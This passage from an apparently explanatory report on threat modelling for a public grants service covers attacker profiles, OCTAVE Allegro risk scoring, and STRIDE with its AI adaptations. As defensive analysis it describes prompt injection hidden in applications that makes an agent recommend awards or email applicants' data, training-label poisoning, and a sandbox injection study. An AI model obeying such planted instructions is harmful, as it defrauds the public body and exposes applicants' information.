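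Apruzzese and colleagues also object to how researchers measure the resources an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 covered attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The usual measure is the number of queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject, and a criminal short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

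For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023, about what access outsiders have. White-box evasion requires attackers to both query the model and obtain the model itself, and outsiders could do both in 4.1% of cases. They could query the model, whether or not they could also obtain it, in 34.6% of cases. Only 6.6% of respondents said their training data was publicly accessible.

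The survey also found that researchers concentrate on uncommon situations. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. The attacks in many evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Respondents more commonly allowed none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues still found that the conditions for all six types of attack they studied exist somewhere in practice.

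Defenders of the stronger assumptions have two main replies. The first is that absence from an incident database proves little, since victims may not notice an attack or may prefer not to publicise it. The survey supports this indirectly, because its question about how likely respondents would be to notice an attack produced answers too uninformative to use. The survey also counts only the routes that practitioners know about, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be higher. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise answer their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new search.

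The other reply is that states have resources that criminals lack. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point to a lone security researcher who compromised the safety limits of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by planting text in public code repositories on which it was trained. They argue that a state could do far more, and that it gains a reason to try as government agencies come to depend on AI. They concede to the sceptics that states have historically sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, and they think sabotage that merely makes a model perform worse is unlikely at current levels of AI capability. Their argument is strongest for intelligence and defence systems and rather weak for those in a grants office.

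The dispute also matters less than its slogan suggests, because an attacker can often do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker might make random changes and keep the ones that work, which is slower but exploits the same weakness in the model. A department can reasonably use both kinds of attacker for different purposes. The poorly resourced, ill-informed attacker is the better guide to what will probably happen, and so to ranking risks. The white-box attacker is useful in tests because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it shows how a system holds up in the worst case.

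### Profiles for the grants service

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge and access | Resources and tolerance of being caught | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicant | One undeserved grant | Black-box; writes an application and sees the outcome | Little money; own name at stake | Yes |
| Organised crime | Many grants for invented firms | Black-box, but compares many outcomes; may buy staff logins | Can pay for tools and identities; leaders may be abroad | Yes, with the largest losses |
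| Foreign state | Firms' technical and financial plans | Could break into the department or a supplier and take the weights | Very large; prefers to stay unnoticed | Yes for stealing files, unlikely for changing scores |
| Insider | Money or a favour for a friend | Grey-box or better; may change labels, rules or case notes | Needs little money; job and liberty at stake | Yes |
| Supplier | Commercial use of data, or hiding a fault | Sees prompts; the vendor controls the language model | Large; contract and reputation at stake | Unlikely as an attacker, plausible as a route for others |
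| Activist | Publicity or delay | Black-box; can submit applications | Little money; may want the credit | Yes for embarrassment or disruption |

The gang deserves the most attention because it can learn about the classifier by submitting 50 applications with small differences and seeing which ones the department pays. A single rejected applicant learns almost nothing. The gang's applications also enter the archive used for training, so the grants service is among the minority of organisations whose training data outsiders can influence.

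A foreign state has little use for £8,000 but may want the fictional department's files. The department funds AI and robotics firms, and the files describe what those firms are building and how short of money they are. A state that wanted the files would probably use an ordinary intrusion, as in Taiwan, where the attack also reached companies that supply the government's IT. The table therefore treats suppliers mainly as a route for attackers. A vendor has little reason to cheat the scheme itself, but anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems may be able to read the department's prompts.

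The insider profile should cover anyone who holds an insider's login. Mac Cord (2026) reports a Brazilian case, not involving AI, in which intruders used public servants' stolen credentials to tamper with court warrants. One login was used for 102 insertions, changes and deletions. A teenager confessed. In the grants service, a similar login could be enough to change the classifier's training labels. The thief would need to know which column to edit, but would not need to understand machine learning.

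None of the cases above involves activists attacking a public body's AI, so the evidence for them is the weakest of the six attackers. The nearest precedent is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on NIST's list of poisoning attacks, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016 for no financial gain. Activists could not get such a quick result from the grants classifier, because it retrains only once a year. They could get one from the language-model agent by submitting a single application that makes it send an absurd email under the department's name, then taking a screenshot of the email.

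## Assessing risks to the public service with OCTAVE Allegro

The attacker profiles describe who might attack the grants service, but not how much damage each attack would do. OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation) is a family of methods in which the team first establishes the organisation's purpose and which losses would harm it most, and then looks for threats.

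### Where the method came from

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, a research centre that the US Department of Defense sponsors, published the first OCTAVE framework in September 1999. According to *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007), the SEI developed the method with a telemedicine research centre to help the Defense Department comply with HIPAA, the 1996 US law that protects health records.

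The original method suits organisations with 300 or more employees. It involves workshops with managers and staff, followed by a technical search for vulnerabilities. A smaller version, OCTAVE-S, reached version 1.0 in 2005 and is for organisations of about 100 people or fewer. It skips the workshops because a team of three to five insiders should already know what they would reveal. The Software Engineering Institute's *OCTAVE-S V1.0* still runs to ten volumes, with separate workbooks for systems, applications and people.

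By 2007 the institute had found that some users spent so much effort collecting data that they struggled to reach the analysis. Others stopped after the vulnerability scan, mistaking a list of vulnerabilities for a list of risks. OCTAVE Allegro, the streamlined version published that year, drops the workshops, the scanning tools and a survey of security practices. A local government, Clark County in Nevada, helped to shape the method by piloting it. Caralli and colleagues report teams of one to seven people, about a day and a half of training, and up to several days for a team's first assessment of one asset.

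### The eight steps

1. Set criteria for measuring harm to the organisation, and rank the kinds of harm.
2. Choose a critical information asset and write a profile of it.
3. List the asset's containers, the places where it is stored, moved or processed.
4. Brainstorm "areas of concern", the dangers that come to mind first.
5. Expand these into threat scenarios, and use questionnaires to find more.
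6. Record what each scenario would do to the organisation.
7. Score each risk.
8. Decide whether to accept, mitigate, defer or transfer each risk.

Step 1 needs senior managers because every later score depends on it. Allegro's worksheets list five standard areas of harm: reputation, finance, productivity, safety and health, and fines and legal penalties. The user fills in the thresholds and may add or delete areas.

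A public body should probably change the list. Apart from safety and health, the standard areas all measure harm to the organisation itself. In the hospital example that accompanies the method, the consequences of exposing a patient's billing data are lawsuits, fines and a poorer public image for the hospital. Nobody records what the exposure does to the patient. The grants department therefore writes its own five areas, one of which is hardship to applicants. The most important area gets the highest rank. All the figures here are invented:

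| Impact area | Rank | Low (1) | Moderate (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality and public trust | 5 | Complaints the department can settle itself | A regulator or auditor asks for records | A court ruling against the department, or a public investigation |
| Hardship to applicants | 4 | Fewer than 50 honest applicants lose a grant or wait months for it | 50 to 500 | More than 500 |
| Money | 3 | Under £100,000 | £100,000 to £1 million | Over £1 million |
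| Continuity | 2 | Service stops for less than a day | One to five days | Longer |
| Staff time | 1 | Under 100 hours | 100 to 5,000 hours | More |

The team applies Allegro to one asset at a time and repeats the process from Step 2 for the next. The grants service needs at least two rounds, one for current case files and one for the archive of past applications and decisions. Scores from the two rounds are comparable because both use the same criteria.

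The profile for each asset records why it matters, who owns it, and its requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The team also marks the most important requirement. This is probably confidentiality for the case files, but it is integrity for the archive because the archive determines how next year's classifier behaves.

The entry for the owner can cause trouble. In Allegro, the owner is whoever has primary responsibility for the information, and the custodian is whoever runs the systems that hold it. Caralli and colleagues observe that owners are often unaware of their role and leave everything to the IT department. In the grants service, the head of grants should own the archive, because an IT administrator cannot tell whether an old case was correctly labelled "fraudulent".

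### Containers

Containers may be technical, physical or human, and may be inside or outside the organisation. Servers, networks and software are technical containers, while paper files and backup tapes are physical ones. People are containers because they carry information in their heads. The Allegro guide gives the example of a secretary who has no formal access to medical records but sees them as files pass around the office.

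Information inherits the weaknesses of every container it enters. Controls are applied to containers because they cannot be applied to the information itself. If several assets share a container, its controls should be strong enough for the most sensitive one, although Caralli and colleagues say that in practice the controls often fail to match what each asset needs.

The team can take much of the container list for the grants case files from the data flow diagram: the grants product, the retrieval store, the logs and the language-model vendor's systems. The three container worksheets help the team add containers that the diagram tends to miss, such as printed applications in a drawer, officers who remember a firm's finances, and the vendor's support engineers. A free chatbot that staff use unofficially and any firm that stores data for a supplier are also external containers.

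### Is a trained model a container?

When the department trains its fraud classifier, each old application slightly changes the model's weights. The Allegro guide predates this use of case records and does not cover it, so the team has to work from the guide's definition of a container. The machine that runs the training is a container because it processes the records. Whether the finished weights are also a container depends on which security requirement is being assessed.

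For confidentiality, the team should treat the weights as a container unless tests give good reason not to. The weights are vulnerable to membership inference, and some language models can reproduce passages from their training text. Someone who steals the weights may therefore learn something about an applicant without accessing the archive.

The weights are not a container of the record for integrity purposes, because changing them does not alter the application in the archive. However, a corrupted record can corrupt the model, so the weights need their own profile as a separate asset. The weights also do not help with availability, since a department that lost its archive could not rebuild it from the classifier.

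If the department corrects or deletes an applicant's record in the archive, it still has to retrain the classifier to remove the record's effect on the weights. The department's dated copies of the classifier contain the same traces of the record, so they belong on the list too.

Allegro's worksheet for people may fit a language model better than its worksheet for technical systems. Information in a model's weights, like information in a person's memory, is hard to inspect or erase and may be disclosed in conversation. The questionnaire for people includes a question about whether someone could pass on information in an altered form. Language models commonly do this when they summarise case files, although a footnote describes it as unlikely for people.

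If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor's systems are an external container for every prompt, whether or not the vendor trains on them. If the contract allows training, the weights of the vendor's future models may also become a container, which the department cannot inspect or recall.

### Two threats, and what the questionnaires miss

The team describes each Allegro threat scenario by its actor, means, motive and outcome. The outcome is disclosure, modification, destruction or loss, or interruption. The team also notes which security requirement the scenario would breach.

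The first hypothetical threat is a set of instructions hidden in an application. The actor is a gang with 200 fake firms. It puts white text on a white background in each business plan, telling the language model to recommend the award and write a reassuring note to the case file. The motive is money. The outcome is modification of the case files, and possibly disclosure if the agent can be tricked into emailing someone else's details.

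The second risk is corruption of the training labels. Before the annual retraining, an intruder uses a stolen staff login to open the archive and relabels old frauds that resemble the gang's firms as honest. The intruder also labels some honest start-ups as fraudulent to keep investigators busy elsewhere. The outcome is again modification, which violates the archive's integrity requirement.

Analysts using Allegro's questionnaires would easily identify the second threat. They have to answer whether an employee or an outsider could access a technical container, accidentally or deliberately, and modify the information so that it can no longer be used as intended, which someone with a stolen login could do.

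They work badly for the first threat because the gang never gains access in the ordinary sense. It fills in a public form, as the department invites everyone to do. A team that reads the question literally could answer "no" and move on. The same applies to a fraudster whose undetected claims are archived as honest ones.

A further list covers technical failures such as software and hardware defects, crashes, malicious code and power cuts. It includes back doors alongside viruses and worms, so the term refers to a hostile program rather than behaviour hidden in a model. The list has no entry for a model that grows less accurate as the world changes. None of the outcomes quite describes an agent sending an email it should not have.

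The department can add its own questions, such as whether someone using the service as intended could supply text or data that changes how a model treats this asset or anyone else's. The questionnaires would still work at the level of whole containers, so the team also needs to search the system's individual components, which it can do with STRIDE.

### The relative risk score

In Step 7 the team gives each threat a value of low (1), moderate (2) or high (3) in every impact area, multiplies it by the area's rank, and adds up the results:

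score = Σ rᵢ × vᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of area i and vᵢ is the value.

| Impact area | Rank | Hidden instructions: value | Score | Corrupted labels: value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality and public trust | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Hardship to applicants | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Money | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Continuity | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff time | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **36** | | **32** |

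If the hidden instructions work for all 200 firms, the gang collects £1.6 million at the average award of £8,000. The team rates this loss as high. Up to 200 honest applicants may miss out as a result, which the team rates as moderate. It rates legality as high because it expects a public investigation into how an applicant could dictate the department's case notes.

The gang gains less from corrupted labels, because they only improve each false application's chances. The attacker profiles' estimate of £480,000 would rate as moderate. Hardship rates as high, because the new classifier may send 2,000 honest start-ups for closer checks and keep them waiting for months. Both threats leave staff with many files to recheck, but neither stops the service.

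Teams that choose to use probability rate each threat high, medium or low in Step 5. In Step 8 they combine that rating with the score in a matrix that sorts risks into four pools:

| Score | High probability | Medium probability | Low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 45 | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
| 16 to 29 | Pool 2 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
| 0 to 15 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 | Pool 4 |

The suggested response is to mitigate risks in Pool 1, mitigate or defer those in Pool 2, defer or accept those in Pool 3, and accept those in Pool 4.

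Any applicant can try hidden instructions with almost no effort, so the team rates their probability as high and puts the threat in Pool 1. Corrupting the labels takes a working login and some knowledge of the archive, so the team rates its probability as medium and puts it in Pool 2. If the department already requires a second login check and the team lowers that rating to low, the threat drops to Pool 3, where the suggested response includes accepting it. However, Caralli and colleagues tell teams to look back at the impact values and not to accept any risk that could have serious consequences, so the department would have to depart from the matrix's suggestion here.

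### How far to trust the numbers

Caralli and colleagues say that only the order of the scores matters, not the differences between them. The department can therefore conclude from scores of 36 and 32 that the first threat ranks higher, but not that it is an eighth worse. Even the order can depend on one judgement on which reasonable people could differ. If the team decided that wrongly delaying 2,000 honest firms would also end in a court ruling, the legality value for corrupted labels would rise from 2 to 3 and the total from 32 to 37, moving that threat above the other.

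Adding the area scores also lets several moderate harms outweigh one severe harm. A threat that is moderate in every area scores 30, while a threat that ends in a court ruling against the department but is low in every other area scores 25. The problem is worse when the severe harm is in a low-ranked area. In one illustration in the Allegro guide, safety and health ranks last, so a risk that would kill someone scores just two points more than the same risk with no injuries.

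A more obvious fault in the matrix is that its row for scores of 0 to 15 can hold only threats that are low in every area. The ranks of the five areas add up to 15, so scores range from 15 to 45. Of the 243 ways to assign three values to five areas (3⁵), 129 give a score of 30 or more, 113 give a score between 16 and 29, and one gives 15.

At medium or low probability, the other two rows lead to the same pool. So unless a threat is low in every area, its carefully worked-out impact score affects its pool only when its probability is high. If its probability is medium or low, the rough guess at that probability alone decides the pool.

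Adding a sixth impact area makes the matrix unusable with its existing score ranges. The ranks then add up to 21, so scores run from 21 to 63. No score falls in the lowest row, and some exceed the upper limit of the highest. The guide's comparison of a score of 48 with one of 25 may assume six areas, since 48 is impossible with five. A department that adds areas has to set new score ranges.

For teams that leave out probability, which is optional, the guide suggests sorting the risks by score and dividing the list into four equal pools. The top pool will always hold a quarter of the risks, even if they are all mild, and the bottom pool will hold another quarter, even if those are severe. Adding ten trivial risks to the list would move some serious ones up a pool even if nothing in the service had changed.

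The hospital example leaves out probability and contains an arithmetic error. The total for one risk, a disgruntled clerk who bills for procedures that never took place, is listed as 37 but should be 33 based on the hospital's own ranks. Both totals fall in the highest score range, so the error does no harm in this case. But a department that adds up dozens of worksheets by hand should expect a few such errors and would do better to use a spreadsheet.

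These faults are in Steps 7 and 8, and the earlier steps are sounder. They require senior managers to state in advance how much hardship or loss they regard as serious, and listing the containers reveals forgotten copies of data. A department could keep Steps 1 to 6 and rank the results with a different scoring scheme.

### Validation and use on AI systems

There is little evidence that Allegro works. For the 2014 doctoral thesis *Validating the OCTAVE Allegro Information Systems Risk Assessment Methodology*, Keating followed an assessment at George Fox University, a small private university in Oregon with few IT staff and no dedicated risk manager. The staff found the method relatively easy to understand, and it helped them identify security concerns and prioritise their projects.

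That is useful for a small public body with similar limits, but it is only one case, and one of Keating's advisers, Carol Woody, had co-written the OCTAVE-S guide. The thesis tested whether people could use the method and whether they found the results helpful, but not whether the risks they ranked highest later did the most harm.

There appears to be no published account of anyone using OCTAVE on an AI system. The nearest adaptation is *Security of IT/OT Convergence* (2023), which concerns industrial sites where office computers connect to the systems that run machinery. It bases an automated assessment on parts of Allegro and an international security standard. Its reason for automating is that working through the worksheets by hand takes a very long time and can delay an assessment considerably, though Allegro is presented as the quick version of OCTAVE.

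Applying Allegro to the grants service is therefore an extrapolation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that people who applied established safety and security methods to AI lost sight of the setting and the stage of a system's life for which each method was meant. This concern applies to some extent here, because organisations had traditionally used OCTAVE on systems already in operation. In 2007 its developers only expected that Allegro would also work during design, when a department can still change a new AI service cheaply.

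### OCTAVE FORTE

The institute released a successor, OCTAVE FORTE ("For the Enterprise"), in November 2020. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *SEI Releases OCTAVE FORTE Model for Enterprise Risk Management* (2020), users of earlier versions had reported a gap between technical analysis and the business case that executives need before they will pay for a response. FedVTE's *OCTAVE*, a US government training course, describes a ten-step process that begins with a structure for deciding who handles which risks, a statement of how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and written policy. The team turns to critical services and assets only after these are in place.

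The institute says organisations can use FORTE and Allegro together, so FORTE does not make Allegro obsolete. The course presents FORTE as a way to make Allegro's findings usable by executives. The grants department will have to decide who should see a Pool 1 risk and how soon, and FORTE helps with that, but it does not fill the gaps in Allegro's questionnaires.

In *Cyber Risk Management*, Tucker (2025), who created FORTE, gives a sample risk tolerance statement with numerical likelihoods. Risks that are 75% to 99% likely go to executives, those that are 30% to 74% likely go to managers, and those that are 1% to 29% likely stay with front-line staff. These bands are clearer than "high, medium or low", but they don't state the period they cover. A threat with a 20% chance of happening each year has a 67% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.8⁵), so it could belong to front-line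 staff or to managers, depending on the period used.

Tucker also allows a shortcut for rating likelihood, based on whether the event has happened in the same industry within the past one, two or five years. Under that rule, deepfake attacks on government identity checks would go straight to executives, because police learned of the Gujarat case in April 2026. Poisoning of a public body's training data might not qualify for even the lowest band, because the known cases all affected other kinds of organisation. Victims may never notice poisoning, so a department that uses the shortcut should estimate the likelihood of such threats itself.

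## Finding threats with STRIDE and its adaptations for machine learning

With STRIDE, the analyst moves from Allegro's containers to the individual parts of the data flow diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the checklist at Microsoft in 1999 to help software developers recognise common attacks, according to Jaal's *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (2024). Its letters stand for six types of threat, each of which violates one security property.

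### The six types

The Government Cyber Unit sorted the 14 threats to its fictional grants service by type:

| Type | Meaning | Property violated | Threats in the UK example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | Authenticity | 2: reused passwords on the public login and on the staff login |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Integrity | 2: uploaded malware; a false bank account for a grant |
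| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | Non-repudiation | 2: an official denies authorising a grant; someone clears the logs |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone with no right to it | Confidentiality | 3: intercepted traffic; theft by the cloud provider's staff; theft from the database |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | Availability | 3: an overloaded website; an overloaded staff network connection; hardware failure |
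| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation | 2: an applicant gains staff rights; an attacker gets in through a supplier |

None of the 14 threats involves a model, because the fictional service has no AI. A department that added the fraud classifier and the language-model agent would still face all 14, and would have to find the threats these additions introduce itself.

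### Working through the diagram

Not every threat type applies to every element. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the usual scheme in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. The analyst checks external entities for spoofing and repudiation; data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six types. Some versions add repudiation for data stores that hold logs.

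The number of questions is therefore

n = 2E + 3S + 3F + 6P

where E, S, F and P are the numbers of external entities, data stores, data flows and processes. The AI part of the grants service has three external entities (applicants, grants officers and suppliers' engineers) and four stores (case files, archive, retrieval store and logs). It also has the seven flows that cross a trust boundary and six processes: the training process, the classifier, the software that assembles prompts, the vendor's model and the agent's two tools. That makes 6 + 12 + 21 + 36 = 75 questions. Some will turn up nothing and others will turn up several threats.

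Before starting, the team writes down its assumptions, because they determine which threats apply. If it assumes a connection is unencrypted, for example, it can skip every threat that involves breaking encryption. It can also save time by treating similar elements as one, since whatever it finds about eavesdropping on one internal connection probably holds for the others.

For the two AI components, the search might produce this table:

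| Type | Fraud classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A rogue program on the department's network poses as the classifier and returns low scores | A server poses as the vendor's model and collects applicants' data |
| Tampering | An intruder changes labels in the archive; an applicant words a false claim so that it scores low | An intruder puts a false rule in the retrieval store; an applicant hides instructions in a business plan |
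| Repudiation | Someone changes a label and the archive does not record who | An officer blames the agent for a case note, and the logs cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Someone with a copy of the weights works out which firms were in the training data | The agent emails one applicant's finances to another |
| Denial of service | A gang submits hundreds of applications designed to score high, so staff have no time for real suspects | Very long attachments use up the department's budget with the vendor |
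| Elevation of privilege | An intruder takes over the training process, whose account can also edit live cases | An applicant's hidden text makes the agent use its file-writing tool |

The label change and the unrecorded edit are easy to find, because an analyst would ask the same questions about any database. The threat from the applicant's own text is harder to find, because an analyst who considers whether anyone could tamper with the flow from applicant to case files may note that the connection is encrypted and move on. Encryption doesn't stop the applicant from writing misleading text in the first place. For every flow that ends in a model, the team should ask whether someone could change the data in transit, and then whether the legitimate sender could write it to mislead.

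### Adding an attack tree

A STRIDE table lists threats one at a time, but an attacker often needs several of them to succeed. Attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in a 1999 article, show these combinations. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that must all succeed.

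In this tree, a gang wants the department to pay a grant to a fake firm. The gang needs both A and B. The costs are invented, except for A1, which reuses the £50,000 guess from the attacker profiles.

- **A. The application avoids closer checks** (A1 or A2)
  - A1. The gang finds wording that the classifier scores as safe: £50,000
  - A2. The gang corrupts the classifier's training labels (both steps)
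    - Buy a staff login: £3,000
    - Learn which records to change, and change them: £5,000
- **B. A grants officer approves the award** (B1, B2 or B3)
  - B1. Hidden instructions make the agent recommend it: £500
  - B2. Forged documents persuade the officer: £2,000
  - B3. The gang bribes the officer: £20,000

Where the branches are alternatives, the analyst takes the lowest cost, and where the attacker needs all of them, the analyst adds the costs. A costs min(50,000, 3,000 + 5,000) = £8,000 and B costs £500, so the cheapest attack costs £8,500. Removing the hidden instructions raises that only to £10,000, because the gang can still use forgery. A second login check that defeats a stolen password raises it to £50,500, so on these figures the best first step in protecting the classifier is this ordinary control on staff accounts.

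Jaal combined STRIDE with attack trees in a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology. He analysed a conceptual healthcare system in which wearable sensors feed a central system and an in-house model makes predictions for patients and doctors. He carried out no attacks. He found that STRIDE alone could have given good results, but the trees alone could not, because some of the standard trees are dated. Four experts who answered his questionnaire agreed that all 11 of his distinct threats were relevant. Some also suggested rogue employees and backdoors, which he had left out as conventional.

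Jaal also concludes that an attack specific to AI needs a conventional attack first. In the grants tree, this is true of A2, which starts with a stolen login, but not of A1 and B1, which need only an application form. His scope excluded systems that act mainly as chatbots, which may be why he did not encounter this exception.

### Microsoft's 2019 guidance

Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance as a supplement to Microsoft's existing threat modelling process. They wanted security engineers and data scientists to be able to discuss attacks on models without having to learn each other's trade. The first half consists of questions for a security review, including those about poisoned data that shaped the trust boundary around the grants archive. Several others suit a public body well:

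- If the model's outputs were wrong but caused no errors, how would you know?
- What would it take to make the model deny access to legitimate users?
- Does the model return raw confidence scores, which an attacker could record?
- What would happen if someone copied the model?

The second question is the most useful for the grants service. An attacker could cause a fraud classifier to stop honest applicants, but most people looking for ways to cheat it think only of fraudulent applicants who pass.

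The second half lists 11 attacks, from altered inputs and poisoned data to flaws in the software underneath the model. For most of them, it gives defences, a severity rating and a "traditional parallel" from ordinary security. The list dates from November 2019 and has no entry for prompt injection. The closest entry is "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a model do a task its owner never intended. Marshall and colleagues expected the owner simply to disable the offender's account. That would do little about instructions hidden in a grant application, since the agent may obey them before anyone notices.

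In Shostack + Friends' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Adam Shostack, who once headed threat modelling for Microsoft's secure development programme, welcomed the guidance but criticised its use of review questions. Such questions imply that a security adviser arrives at the end of a project, when changes are expensive. He suggested putting them in the future tense, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?" and the team has to design an answer. He also noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity, while there was very little about bias. For a benefits or grants office, bias matters more than trolling or bad publicity.

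### The first STRIDE-AI: how each asset could fail

Two unrelated frameworks are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani published the first in 2021 and extended it in 2022. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, describe it as the work closest to their own. Mauri and Damiani's framework starts from failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that engineers first used in military and aerospace projects. For each asset, the team doing the analysis records its purpose, the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure. The team then matches each failure to a security property and a STRIDE type.

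For example, the function of the grants archive is to supply the training process with correctly labelled cases. One possible failure is a wrong label, which a tired officer or an intruder could introduce. The effect is a classifier that treats a kind of fraud as honest. The property violated is integrity, so the STRIDE threat type is tampering. Because the team looks for the failure before the culprit, it also finds accidents.

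The framework redefines the six properties for machine learning. It counts a model as available only if its outputs still serve their purpose, whereas a website only has to respond. A classifier that replies instantly but no longer recognises fraud is therefore unavailable. This definition covers ageing models, which Allegro's questionnaires leave out.

The definition of confidentiality is more exact. Let F be a model trained on a data set f. Replace one record e in f with a random record, and train a second model F′ on the altered set. The data set is confidential if observing F in use reveals no more about e than observing F′ does. Some models fail this test badly. A nearest neighbour classifier, for example, decides each new case by finding the most similar training record, so it must store those records, and anyone who obtains the model also obtains them.

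The test case was a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them digitally. The readings then go to the energy company's platform, where the company labels them, and on to a second platform that trains the model. The analyst considered whether an attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or by flipping the labels on genuine ones. The loggers' signatures let the analyst rule out injected readings but not flipped labels, because the company adds the labels after the logger signs the data.

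The grants service has the same gap. Even if the department required every applicant to sign their application digitally, an intruder could still change a label from "fraudulent" to "honest", because staff add the labels months later. The labels need separate protection, such as a record of who set each one and when.

In the solar case, someone with remote access to the training platform could also move the model from its graphics chip to a slower, ordinary processor, a threat few people would look for. The move would double the time each prediction takes and leave the operators with outdated predictions.

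Von der Assen and colleagues point out that the framework requires the analyst to do the mapping by hand, and that its developers evaluated it on one case without outside users. Kumar and colleagues add that starting from assets may suit the developers of AI software better than the organisations that buy it. For example, a department can list the ways its own archive might fail, but can say little about training data that a vendor has never shown it.

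### The second STRIDE-AI: a sandbox test

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six types and give each one a counterpart in AI:

| Type | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records what users type |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants a backdoor through the training data |
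| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone turns off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Inputs designed to make the model use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt persuades the model to ignore its safety training |

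The mapping is easy to remember, but it narrows each type to roughly one attack. A team that followed it literally would consider poisoning under tampering and could miss the applicant who rewords a claim. The mapping works better as a set of prompts used alongside the ordinary meanings of the STRIDE types.

The framework has six phases, from defining the scope to reporting, and includes its own scoring scale. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried it on a chatbot running Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model, in a sandbox (a test environment with no real users). The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails, much as the grants agent reads applications. The researchers identified indirect prompt injection through those emails as a likely threat.

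They then wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times because a language model's answers vary. An attack counted as a success if the chatbot strayed from its assigned task, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the results. In the first round, 80% of attacks succeeded. The researchers then stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails to show the model where outside text began and ended. The success rate fell to 15%.

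The published figures are probably rounded, since each category had 30 runs and the reported 85% rate for role-play attacks would mean 25.5 successes. More importantly, the test measured only two defences on one small model. It did not compare the framework with ordinary STRIDE or with a competent tester who used no framework, so it gives little reason to think the mapping finds threats that other methods miss. Prompt injection was already the best-known attack on such chatbots. A gang that learned about the markers would also write new prompts to get round them, and even at a 15% success rate it could expect one success in about seven attempts.

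### Three other methods

ADMIn, by Kumar and colleagues, starts from known attacks. The team using it takes a standard diagram of AI software development, deletes the steps that do not apply, and checks each remaining step against a list of attacks on data, models and inputs. The team can also relate the results to STRIDE, but neither of the two software teams that tried ADMIn did so. One had built an app that identifies New Zealand species from photographs. Its code and data were already public, so the team could dismiss theft and concentrate on poisoning. The other, whose software finds potholes in images of roads, learned that its private training data could be stolen.

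ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues, automates part of the search for threats. A user draws the system with the tool's AI symbols, and the software looks up threats to each asset in public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS. In one experiment, four experts modelled the threats to a healthcare data platform and found 44. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool on the same platform, and four of them, including a pharmacist, identified all the relevant threats. The tool offered them 96 threats, including all 44, so they were choosing from a list, which is easier than thinking of threats unaided. Users still have to discard the less relevant threats themselves.

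The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the MAESTRO framework for agents. It divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents the system interacts with. The analyst then looks for threats within and between the layers. MAESTRO would suit a department with many agents better than the grants service, which has one.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and a STRIDE-based method to a small company's system, in which language models process customers' emails and attachments and write market reports. The three methods found different threats, and all gave limited help with some risks, particularly those from suppliers and from the way people use the system. Both gaps are a problem for government, where contractors do much of the building and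 a busy officer may approve whatever an AI agent recommends. A team using any of these methods should separately review the risks from its suppliers and from the way its staff use the system.

### How much STRIDE users find

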